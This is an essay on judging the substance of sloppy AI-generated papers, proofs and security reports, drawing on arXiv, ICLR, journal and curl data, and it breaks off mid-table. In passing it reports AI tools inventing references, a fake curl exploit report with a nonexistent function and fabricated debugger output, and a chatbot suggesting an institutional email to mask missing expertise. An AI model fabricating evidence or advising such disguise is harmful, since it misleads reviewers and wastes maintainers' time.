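# How to judge the technical merit of sloppy AI-generated work

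## The reviewer's problem and the two ways to be wrong

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write research papers, mathematical proofs, reports of security flaws and changes to software. Much of this output, commonly called "slop", looks careless. It is long and repetitive, and it cites papers that do not exist. But some of it is correct. Editors, conference reviewers and software maintainers who have to decide what to do with such work need to know whether it has technical merit, meaning that its main claim is true and worth knowing. They can no longer judge this well from how the text looks.

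An *artifact* is anything submitted for judgment, such as a paper, a proof, a bug report or a code change. Its *core claim* is the statement that would make it worth having if true. In a proof, this is the theorem, and in a security report, it is the assertion that an attacker can do a particular harm to a particular version of a program. A paper may assert hundreds of things, but usually only one or two are the reason to read it. A *surface cue* is any feature a reader can see without checking the work, such as wording, formatting, length, the author's name or a notice that AI helped write it.

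### More work than readers

arXiv, the free online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about double the 20,569 that Boboris reports for September 2024 in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Boboris explains, on arXiv's behalf, that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people could write papers. Volunteer moderators once had to restrain only the people who far exceeded that limit, and they have no more time now than they did then.

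Conferences and journals have a harder problem, because they promise an expert reading. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of that reading, and that nearly all reviewers are unpaid. The chairs of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, observe in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that expert review requires many experts, and that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough. ICLR now limits how many papers each author may submit, and other venues, including the journal TMLR, are trying new mechanisms.

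Security reports are fewer, but each one takes longer. curl, a program for moving data over networks, runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps thirty billion installations. In *The pressure* (2026), its founder, Stenberg, writes that curl now receives more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Someone has to verify each claim and assess its severity. If the flaw is real, the team also writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code and drafts a public advisory. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a report takes two to eight hours, none of it budgeted. Other projects have had similar trouble with pull requests (proposals to merge new code into a program), though Stenberg had not yet seen this at curl in January 2026.

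arXiv's answer was a cap. Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, gives the terms: two submissions per person per month and three active at once, with rejected papers counting toward the total. Avasthi objects that volunteers' spare hours, and no longer the pace of research, now determine how much science enters the record. As a description that seems right. But a venue without a cap has the same hours to spend, and there the shortage shows up as a backlog, or as careless reading.

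### Substance, presentation and origin

A hurried reader tends to confuse three things that can vary independently. The *substance* of an artifact is its core claim and the support for it, such as the steps of the argument, the data, or the crash that a test program triggers. The *presentation* is how the author set this out. The *origin* is who or what produced it, such as a known laboratory, an unknown student, or a model working mostly alone.

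*arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, 2026) describes defects that can now get an author suspended for a year. They include references to papers that do not exist and remarks the chatbot left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. An invented reference is strong evidence that the text is AI-generated and that nobody read it before posting it, but a theorem in the same paper can still be true. The leftover instruction is more serious because it suggests that the paper's numbers are made up, which would be a flaw in the work itself. arXiv can reasonably punish both as carelessness, but punishing an author's conduct does not settle whether the result holds.

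Substance also involves more than correctness. The ICLR chairs judge a paper on correctness, meaning whether its main claims come with convincing evidence, and on significance, meaning whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. They regard correctness as mostly objective and significance as entirely subjective, though verifying correctness can take a huge amount of work. They think current AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when the answers are correct. So a reviewer can spend a day checking a proof and find no gap in it, but the theorem may interest no one.

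### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

A reviewer either accepts or rejects, and the core claim either holds up or does not.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Core claim is sound and worth having** | Correct acceptance: other people can use the result | False dismissal: the author loses the credit and everyone else loses the result |
| **Core claim is wrong or unsupported** | False acceptance: other people rely on an error | Correct rejection: the only cost is the time spent checking |

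A reviewer makes a *false dismissal* by rejecting an artifact whose core claim is sound and worth having, and a *false acceptance* by accepting one whose core claim is wrong or unsupported. A true but trivial claim fits neither definition, and a reviewer who rejects it loses very little.

A false dismissal harms the author first, then everyone who would have used the result, usually without their knowing it. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that returned a manuscript unread because, as its editors wrote, reviewing capacity had not kept pace with a dramatic increase in submissions. Nobody can say whether that dismissal was false, since nobody checked, but it hurt the authors either way.

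When a reviewer dismisses a security report that describes a real vulnerability, users go on running the vulnerable program until someone else finds the flaw. Stenberg notes that every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years was rated low or medium, and that the most recent high-severity one dates from October 2023, so a typical miss would probably do modest damage. But curl has thirty billion installations, and missing a severe vulnerability could leave many of them exposed.

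False acceptances hurt the people who trust the verdict. Researchers who build on the result lose months. The ICLR chairs say that people outside the field, who cannot assess the research themselves, treat publication as a mark of credibility when they make policy, business and personal decisions. They also say that institutions rely on it when awarding jobs and grants. In software, a maintainer who believes a false report may patch something that was never broken, and one who merges a bad code change passes the fault on to every user. The operators of a preprint server have less at stake because they never promised that its papers were correct.

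Reviewing mainly takes time, which reviewers spend whether they accept or reject a paper, unless they reject it unread. This is a bad incentive, because rejecting a paper unread takes seconds, and a reviewer who does so by mistake will probably never hear about it. When a reviewer wrongly accepts a paper, some of its readers will find the error and complain. Reviewers who learn only from the mistakes they hear about will drift toward rejecting too much. ICLR makes even its rejected papers public, so outsiders can look for the good ones, but most journals don't.

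### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A reviewer's suspicion before opening a file should depend on the *base rate*, the share of submissions of that kind that turn out to be sound. For years, more than 15% of the reports in curl's reward program described real vulnerabilities. From 2025, Stenberg reports, the share fell below 5%, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. By spring the situation had changed again. In one April week curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly note *Daniel's week* (April 11, 2026).

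One week is a tiny sample, and the count includes only vulnerabilities. Stenberg mentions that the reports often describe bugs with no security consequence, or unclear documentation. The base rate therefore depends on what counts as sound, and the share of reports with something true and useful in them was probably higher than one in seven.

The base rate also determines how much time the team spends per confirmed vulnerability. If every report took Robinson's two to eight hours to check, the team would spend 14 to 56 hours per confirmed vulnerability if one report in seven were real, and 40 to 160 hours if one in twenty were.

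Cues come in after that. The *likelihood ratio* of a cue is how much more often the cue appears in sound work than in unsound work. Suppose, with an invented number, that a short and specific title turns up twice as often on sound reports as on unsound ones, so that its likelihood ratio is 2. One sound report in seven means odds of 1 to 6, and the reviewer multiplies:

(1 to 6) × 2 = 2 to 6, which is one chance in four.

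The cue raises the chance that the report is right, but the report is still more likely to be wrong. If the base rate were one in twenty, the same title would leave that chance just under 10%. People who learned how much to trust a cue in one year, or at one venue, can easily misjudge it in another.

A cue with a likelihood ratio of 1 is useless because it appears equally often in good and bad work. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every security report curl receives uses AI to some degree and that the wording shows it, yet he no longer considers slop a problem. Sounding like a chatbot is therefore now close to useless for telling good reports from bad ones at curl. It may well have been a useful cue a year earlier, when more of the reports were junk.

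Origin is a similar cue. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers. The chairs rejected a quarter of these before full review, and the conference accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Acceptance is only a rough measure of soundness, and reviewers make mistakes, but a gap this large is enough to change the odds that a paper is sound. It is far from enough to judge a particular paper, because the chairs say that many papers in the group were excellent, and the conference accepted them.

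### Why good prose was a reasonable shortcut

Readers have long used the quality of the writing as a quick test of the quality of the work, and this was reasonable. Economists call a visible feature a *costly signal* if it takes effort to produce and people who have the underlying quality can produce it more easily than people who lack it. Clear technical prose used to be one. It took days to write and was very hard to write without understanding the result, and an author who took that much care over the sentences had often taken care over the data too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, call the ability to describe a discovery precisely a "very imperfect" proxy for the care behind it. Even an imperfect proxy is attractive when reading for style takes two minutes and checking the work takes a day.

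arXiv ran on something like this for decades. Singh (2025), in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, reports how its founder, Paul Ginsparg, describes the method: a "one look approximation to peer review", in which an experienced moderator scans a paper for signs that the author does not know the field's literature and methods. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong, with no sign of knowing why physicists think otherwise, would fail. The look worked because the moderator knew the authors, the subfield and its recurring arguments, and because outsiders found it hard to fake an insider's manner.

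With a language model, faking takes almost no effort. Ginsparg told Singh that on a hike, his son asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes they had an abstract in journal style, a typeset paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. They had supplied no technical content. The ICLR chairs call such products "paper-shaped objects". Good prose once had a likelihood ratio well above 1, because careless authors seldom managed it. Now that anyone can generate it, the ratio should fall toward 1, and Ginsparg thinks it could even drop below 1, so that good prose would count against a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues have since measured how much of the signal remains.

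Polished text can therefore be empty, and finding that out takes effort. Ginsparg describes papers whose abstracts and individual paragraphs look reasonable until a reader tries to follow the logic and finds whole steps missing. Some make grand claims in the introduction and never return to them in the conclusion. Stenberg made the same complaint about security reports as early as January 2024, when he said that a better-looking report takes longer to research and discard (quoted in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*). So polish makes bad work more likely to be accepted by mistake, and it increases the effort needed to reject it.

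Clumsy text can also be right, and the clumsiness often has an ordinary cause. The author may be writing in a second language, or may be an outsider who doesn't know the field's conventions. Or a model may have padded a two-line observation about a memory error into four pages of warnings and bullet points. The padding doesn't affect whether the memory error is real. A reviewer who stops reading because of it makes a false dismissal and, for the reasons above, will probably never learn of the mistake.

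Reviewers who stop judging work by its prose may switch to another surface cue. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on the author's pedigree and institution, which would hurt the same people who had just gained a more equal footing from AI help with English. Affiliation is also not especially hard to fake. When Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, it suggested registering with an institutional email address.

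## What surface defects say about the work

Good prose used to raise the odds that a paper was sound, and Ginsparg suspected that it might now lower them. Kusumegi and colleagues, Ginsparg among them, looked for this effect in 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities) between January 2018 and June 2024. To guess who had used a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the vocabulary of the two versions. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if it used words the way the rewrites did.

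The researchers measured writing complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and reversed its sign so that harder text scores higher. For preprints posted since 2023, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for merit. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found this reversal in all three archives and in the reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

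On this measure, a dense paragraph has a likelihood ratio above 1 if a person wrote it and below 1 if a model did, and the reader usually doesn't know which. The reversal looks solid as a correlation for 2023 and early 2024. It is weaker evidence about merit, because publication and review scores both depend on reviewers' judgments, and some reviewers may have just disliked the AI style. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to show causation, and they say their detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's text. Those authors may well be the more careful ones.

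### Whether the reviewers changed or the papers did

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied a similar cue in 32,638 ICLR submissions and 124,615 human reviews over eight years: how heavily an abstract relies on words of three or more syllables that are not technical terms of the field. For each year, Zheng estimated how much the review score changes when this cue rises by one standard deviation and the other measured features of the abstract stay fixed. The estimated change was +0.142 standard deviations in 2018 and −0.015 in 2025.

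Reviewers may have stopped rewarding long words, or the papers that contain them may have become different papers. To tell these apart, Zheng used a *frozen rater*: 81,850 reviews of the 2018 to 2025 submissions that one family of language models had written between February and April 2025, all from the same prompt. The frozen rater applied the same standard to every year's papers, so any movement in its coefficient should come from the papers. Zheng therefore subtracts:

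change in reviewers' preference = change in human coefficient − change in frozen rater's coefficient

The frozen rater's coefficient rose from +0.080 to +0.082. Subtracting that rise from the human reviewers' change between the first and last years gives −0.157 − 0.002 = −0.159, so nearly all of the decline comes from the human reviewers. The yearly figures vary a lot, with the human coefficient down to +0.018 in 2020 and back at +0.080 in 2022, so Zheng relies on the trend over all eight years, which is statistically significant. The same analysis of forty lists of random words showed no comparable decline.

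In 2018–2020, an abstract at the 90th percentile for long words was associated with a score only 0.075 standard deviations higher than a typical abstract's. By 2023–2025, the difference was 0.002 standard deviations.

The random words don't rule out the possibility that reviewers never cared about long words and scored only merit. If long words used to accompany merit and then stopped, as Kusumegi and colleagues' result suggests, the human coefficient would fall even though nobody's taste had changed. The coefficient for a frozen rater that responds to the words themselves would stay flat. Random words never accompanied merit, so they can't test for this. Zheng acknowledges that the subtraction works only if changes in the papers affect both raters in comparable ways. The timing does favor a change of taste, because the human coefficient was already near zero at ICLR 2023, where authors wrote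 before ChatGPT's release and reviewers scored after it, but it had also been near zero in 2020.

Zheng measured the cue only in abstracts, while the frozen rater read full papers. The data come from one conference and one model family, and they can't show whether anyone judged a paper correctly. Under either explanation, long words no longer help an author with human reviewers at ICLR but still help with an AI reviewer that nobody has updated.

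### AI text and desk rejection

A desk rejection is an editor's decision to turn a paper down without sending it to reviewers. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, had access to all such decisions at Organization Science, a management journal. They ran the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 onward through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, which gives each one a score between 0 and 100%. For papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, the outcomes were:

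| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues think that the heavily AI-written papers really were weaker and that editors saw this, probably without recognizing the writing as AI. That may be right, but their data can't establish it, because the only measure of a paper's content is the verdict of editors and reviewers. The results would look the same whether editors noticed real flaws or were put off by the style. The statistical models control for readability, but a formula based on syllable counts and sentence length doesn't measure whether a text sounds like a chatbot. The team also tried to trace rejected papers to other journals, which might have given a second opinion, but could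 not find the vast majority of them.

Teams based entirely at institutions in non-English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjusting for AI use and readability. That gap is larger than the 19 points associated with going from no AI text to all AI text. Differences in topic or methods could explain it, and so could prejudice. When the team compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the link comes from who submits AI-heavy papers, but the comparison uses only authors who submitted more than once and may be too imprecise to detect a real effect. Separating reviewers' prejudice from real weaknesses in the work requires experiments in which reviewers see the same work in different styles, which a later section covers.

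In the Organization Science study, Gartenberg and colleagues also use the Flesch score, but they treat hard-to-read text as poor writing and find that it correlates with rejection. Kusumegi and colleagues call the same quality complexity, and found that it correlates with publication in human-written preprints. The direction of such a cue can therefore differ between fields.

### Three groups of defects

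These studies are about how a text sounds. Other defects are more closely related to the core claim, and it helps to sort them by how closely.

| Group | Examples | Connection to the core claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | Stock phrases, dashes, excessive length | None |
| Ambiguous | Wrong or invented references | Depends on what the reference supports |
| Diagnostic | Results that the authors themselves mark as placeholders | Direct, because the evidence may not exist |

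The distinction between cosmetic and diagnostic defects matters because they turn up in sound work at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal receives 1,000 submissions and 100 of them are sound, a base rate of 10%. A cosmetic defect appears in 60% of the sound papers and 90% of the unsound ones, so 60 sound and 810 unsound papers have it. A paper with that defect has a 60 in 870 chance of being sound, or 6.9%. A diagnostic defect appears in 1% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones, so 1 sound and 90 unsound papers have it. A paper with that defect has a 1 in 91 chance of being sound, or 1.1%.

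Both figures are low, but an editor who rejects every paper with the cosmetic cue loses 60 of the 100 sound papers, while one who rejects every paper with the diagnostic cue loses only one. The cosmetic cue is more useful when it is absent. Papers without it are sound 31% of the time (40 in 130), compared with 10% of all papers, though that may change once authors learn to ask the model for plainer text. Papers without the diagnostic cue are sound 10.9% of the time, barely above the overall rate.

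Reviewers can also err by counting one cue several times. An author who pastes in unedited chatbot text produces stock phrases, dashes and padding all at once. If each has the likelihood ratio of the cosmetic cue above (60/90, or two thirds), applying all three lowers the 10% to 3.2%. But if the three always appear together, the correct figure is still 6.9%.

Cosmetic cues also go out of date. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) tracked the abstracts of 638,937 preprints up to April 2026. Use of the word "delve" rose sharply and then receded, while the trend in em dashes turned upward after ChatGPT's release in all four collections they studied. They use such markers to describe whole populations of papers and caution that the markers do not reliably label a single document.

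### Invented references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles failed to match even before language models, often because software misread the reference, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

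Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare this with an audit in The Lancet that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The figures are hard to reconcile. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% would mean one invented reference for every seven papers. Some of the gap is probably because the Lancet team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and so would have missed invented papers cited without one.

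The increase in invented references is clearer than their overall rate. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, or 2.59% of that year's papers, at ACL conferences, the main venues for research on language processing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that manual checks found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

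Automatic checkers are much less reliable than these counts might suggest. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 hand-verified references. One, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If its error rates were the same on arXiv, where roughly one reference in 250 is invented, fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be about an invented reference. False alarms have misled researchers too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 survey papers on language models, put the rate of fabricated references at 17%. The corrected version attributes that figure to errors in extracting and classifying the citations, and puts the rate at about 0.14%.

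Even when a reviewer has confirmed by hand that a reference doesn't exist, the error may have an innocent explanation. *GhostCite* (2026) analyzes survey answers from 94 researchers, 41.5% of whom copy formatted references into their papers without checking them. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are mostly scattered thinly through papers that otherwise look legitimate. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. One bad reference among fifty is therefore typical, and a list that is half invented is a much worse sign.

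Still, invented references are some evidence of weak work. Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references, so the rejected manuscripts presumably had other problems as well. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references were in papers that the moderators accepted.

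People disagree about how venues should treat fabricated citations. Fortune (2026) reported that papers accepted by the NeurIPS machine learning conference contained invented references. It describes a long-standing norm that even one fabricated citation is in principle grounds for rejection. The reasoning is that references show that the authors have read the work they build on. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, proposes that venues require less discussion of related work, accept a recorded AI-assisted literature search in its place, and judge papers mainly on whether they contain a significant result.

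How much an invented reference harms a work's technical merit depends on how the work uses it. If a proof takes a lemma from a paper that doesn't exist, the lemma has no support and the theorem may fail too. If an experiment claims to beat a published score that doesn't exist, the claimed improvement has no support either. Each is a *load-bearing defect*, an error that makes the core claim fail or leaves it without support. But deleting an invented paper from a list of earlier work on the problem doesn't change the argument. A reviewer can usually tell these cases apart by reading the sentence around the citation.

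Researchers audit references because each one either exists or doesn't, which is easy to check. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) points out that it is difficult to measure how many false technical statements models have put into the literature. A reviewer who spends an afternoon on the bibliography has probably checked the easiest part of the paper and learned little about the rest.

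### Placeholder results

In October 2026 Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, searched ICLR 2027 submissions and arXiv papers for notes in which authors say their own results are not yet real. Shah checked each match by hand and lists 20 submissions and more than a dozen arXiv papers in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026). One submission has notes on five tables like "All values are simulated placeholder results". According to the abstract of one arXiv paper, its method proves 100% of the problems in one test and 90.6% in another, but the caption of the table with those figures reads "Planning scenario, not measured results".

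No stylistic cue is nearly as informative as this. The core claim of such a paper is that the authors measured something, but they have written that they didn't. The idea behind the method could still be good, but the paper offers no evidence for it.

Even here a reviewer has to read what the note covers. One submission on Shah's list uses zeros as placeholders for the uncertainty of other people's published results, which hardly affects the authors' own claim. Two others define "TBD" in a caption as marking pending results, but Shah could find no such entries. Perhaps the authors filled in the real numbers and forgot to update the caption. Shah cautions that these notes do not establish whether anyone ran the experiments, used AI or meant to deceive. The sensible next step is to ask the authors for the raw output.

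### When checking makes the cues irrelevant

All these cues are substitutes for looking at the work, so most of them should stop mattering once a reviewer has looked. In probability theory, one fact *screens off* another if, once the first is known, the second no longer changes the probability of the conclusion. For example, dark clouds make it more likely that the lawn is wet, but only because they bring rain. Someone who has felt the grass learns nothing more from the clouds about whether it is wet.

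Style and origin relate to soundness in much the same way. A famous author's theorem is more likely to be true because famous authors more often have valid proofs. If a reviewer has followed the whole proof and every step holds, then

P(sound | proof checked, author and style known) = P(sound | proof checked).

The theorem is as true from a chatbot as from a professor.

The equation holds only when someone competent checks the work completely, and real checks are usually partial. A reviewer who verifies three lemmas out of ten has to guess about the other seven, and the author's record is relevant to that guess. A reviewer who can't follow the argument can judge only their impression of it. Authors also choose what to show, so a reader may see the one successful run but not the nine that failed. An experienced author is more likely to know of evidence against the claim and to have dealt with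 it. A check can also answer a related question instead of the one that matters. For example, a maintainer may confirm that a program crashes as a security report describes without establishing whether an attacker can exploit the crash.

How much the cues still matter after a paper passes a check depends on how many bad papers would pass it. Take the 10% base rate and the 1.1% left by the diagnostic cue, and suppose (again with invented numbers) that every sound paper passes a quick spot check and so do 30% of unsound ones. Passing raises the probability that the paper is sound from 10% to 27% without the cue and from 1.1% to 3.6% with it, so the reviewer's estimate still depends mostly on the earlier suspicion. If only one unsound paper in a thousand would pass, the probabilities become 99% and 92%, so a strong enough check nearly erases the difference made by the cue.

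### Aaronson's signs and Royen's proof

Mathematicians faced this problem long before language models, because amateurs have always sent them proofs of famous conjectures. In January 2008, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* how to decide within ten minutes whether such a proof is worth reading. He considers only what a reader can infer from the text.

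Some of Aaronson's ten signs are about presentation. The paper isn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, or it spends pages on textbook material, or it waxes poetic about philosophical implications. Others require reading the argument. The paper rests on a misunderstanding of the question, has no new idea, or ignores all earlier work. Its method would also prove something much stronger and possibly false, or conflicts with a known impossibility result, and the paper doesn't mention this. The abstract promises a proof, but by the end the claim has weakened to "seems to work". The last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson calls this sign the slipperiest of the ten, but also the decisive one in many cases.

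Aaronson reckons that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. It was a strong cue in 2008, when nearly every serious author used TeX, but it catches almost nobody now that a chatbot can typeset anything in minutes. Pages of textbook definitions are also a weaker warning sign, because models add them to correct work too. The signs about the argument remain much more useful. A method that would prove a false statement is broken whoever wrote it up, so a reviewer who confirms this flaw has found a defect that invalidates the proof. Aaronson warns that a paper can fail some of the ten tests and be right, or pass them all and be wrong.

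The Gaussian correlation inequality shows how badly the signs can misfire. It concerns any two convex shapes that are symmetric about the same center. If darts land around that center in a bell-curve pattern, the chance that a dart lands in both shapes is at least the product of the separate chances:

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) × P(B).

Experts had tried to prove this for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017), Thomas Royen, a 67-year-old retired German statistician, found a proof in July 2014. He set up a function that equals the right-hand side when the variables are independent and the left-hand side when they have their full correlation, then showed that its derivative is always positive, so the function can only rise from one to the other. The proof takes a few pages, and experts say any graduate student in statistics could follow it.

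Royen typed his proof in Microsoft Word and published it in the Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics, which few experts knew and which listed him as an editor. The paper fails the TeX test on Aaronson's list. To most specialists it would also have failed the test of weak techniques, because Royen used only classic methods and they expected a solution to need bold new ideas in geometry or analysis. Aaronson finds that second test decisive most often, but here it would have counted against a correct proof.

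Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for 30 years, looked at Royen's paper and "knew instantly that it was solved". He helped Royen retype it in LaTeX to make it look more professional, but other experts still seemed dismissive. In 2015, the mathematician Bo'az Klartag received three purported proofs in one email. He checked one, found a mistake, and set aside the other two, including Royen's, for lack of time. The mistake made the other proofs slightly less likely to be correct, but it had no bearing on whether Royen's derivative was positive.

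Royen's presentation was an obstacle. Rafał Latała and his student Dariusz Matlak wrote up the proof again in late 2015. They called the method simple but found the original paper "not too easy to follow", as quoted by ScienceAlert. Their version helped the news spread, but slowly. Tilmann Gneiting, a statistician at an institute 65 miles from the town where Royen had taught, learned of the proof in July 2016, two years after Royen found it.

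## Choosing what to check and measuring false dismissals

Klartag may even have made a sensible bet by setting Royen's proof aside, since experts had failed for decades to prove the result. Every reviewer who lacks the time to check all submissions makes similar bets, and simple arithmetic helps to decide when a check is worth making.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that a reviewer rejects everything they don't check, and count the gain from doing so as zero. A check changes the outcome if it lets in a sound artifact or lets an unsound one slip through, and it takes time in every case. The expected gain from checking is therefore

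p·s·V − (1 − p)·f·L − c

Here p is the base rate of sound work, s is the chance that the check recognizes sound work, and V is the value of accepting that work. An artifact is unsound with probability 1 − p, in which case it passes the check with probability f and then causes a loss L. The check takes time c. V, L and c are in hours of the reviewer's time, so they can be added.

In this example, p is the share of curl's security reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities, which was about 15.5% in spring 2026 and 5% in 2025. The other values are invented: s = 0.9, V = 10 hours, f = 0.05, L = 4 hours and c = 1 hour.

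- At p = 0.155, the gain is 1.395 − 0.169 − 1, or about +0.23 hours per report.
- At p = 0.05, it is 0.45 − 0.19 − 1, or −0.74 hours per report.

With these values, a check breaks even at a base rate of 13%. A reviewer doing the same check on the same kind of report gains time in one year and loses it in another.

One hour is probably too low for curl. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupies three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If the other invented values stay the same, checking at a base rate of 5% is justified only if a real vulnerability is worth at least 38 hours when a check takes 1.5 person-hours, and at least 271 hours when it takes 12. At a base rate of 15.5%, the thresholds are 12 and 87 hours.

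For a program with thirty billion installations, even 271 hours seems easy to justify, and the team did go on checking. But the team puts in all of those hours, and nearly all of the benefit goes to curl's users. Stenberg works on curl full time, while some colleagues may have only three hours a week for it. A check can be worthwhile for the world as a whole and still take more time than a volunteer has. People who disagree about how much a project should check may simply be counting different people's hours.

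Checking in stages helps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a six-minute look passes 80% of sound reports and 10% of unsound ones, and that only the reports that pass get the one-hour check. If 5% of 1,000 reports are sound, 40 sound and 95 unsound ones pass. The team spends 100 hours on quick looks and 135 on full checks, and ends up 106 hours ahead, whereas checking everything would have lost 740 hours. But the team also dismisses 10 of the 50 real vulnerabilities after the quick look.

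The usefulness of a quick look depends heavily on what it tests. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, describes an editor rejecting a paper they don't understand after 10 to 15 minutes. Reiter thinks that many papers written by language models, perhaps most, fail this test because their paragraphs don't form a coherent scientific story. The test takes little time, and readers get little from a paper they can't follow. But a correct proof in a muddled write-up can fail it too, so s may be low for papers like Royen's.

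### curl's reports in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. About 5% described real vulnerabilities, and Stenberg classed about 20% as AI slop. Most of the rest didn't describe real vulnerabilities either, though nobody could immediately tell that an AI had written them. Even a filter that removed all the slop and no real vulnerabilities would have raised the base rate only from 5% to 6.25%, less than half the break-even rate above.

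Some slop took a long time to reject. In May 2025 someone reported an exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, with a test program and debugger output. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the function named in the report didn't exist and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admits he wasted far too much time on it. That same month he announced an instant ban for anyone who submitted slop (Willison, *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*).

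Within months, AI tools were also producing some of the best reports. On August 11, 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for security flaws, reported a real vulnerability in curl. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, calls it the first curl report that seems to have used AI to find a vulnerability accurately. In September, security researcher Joshua Rogers reported another real flaw, though an unrelated bug made it impossible to reach. He then sent a list of more than two hundred possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyzer.

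Stenberg and a colleague, Stefan Eissing, went through the list in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. They judged many of the other items too minor to fix or disagreed with them, but few were complete false alarms. One of the bugs, a memory leak, had been in the code for over a decade. If both worked two eight-hour days, they spent about ten minutes per item and about forty minutes per fix. That is far less than the team spent on an ordinary vulnerability report, so even a list full of trivial items could be worth reading.

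Rogers and the security company Aisle then sent more lists. By mid-October the team had gone through 809 items and fixed about 15% of them, according to *Daniel's week* (October 17, 2025). Most of these fixes were for ordinary bugs, so that figure shouldn't be compared with the similar share of vulnerability reports that curl used to confirm. Willison credits the experience of the person using the tools. That fits the facts, though Rogers also had better tools than someone who pastes source code into a chatbot.

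Junk reports kept coming, and Stenberg suspected that curl's reward money was attracting them. Since 2019, the program had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, offering between $500 and $10,000 for each. By early 2026, he estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real, down from one in six. The program ended on January 31. A few days later, he thought the early data showed little difference.

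The change came in March. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, while reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributes the change mainly to better tools, since HackerOne, the reporting platform, had changed almost nothing. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same shift. Ending the rewards may have helped curl, but it can't explain the shift at the other projects.

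| Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Gain per check, with the invented values |
|---|---|---|
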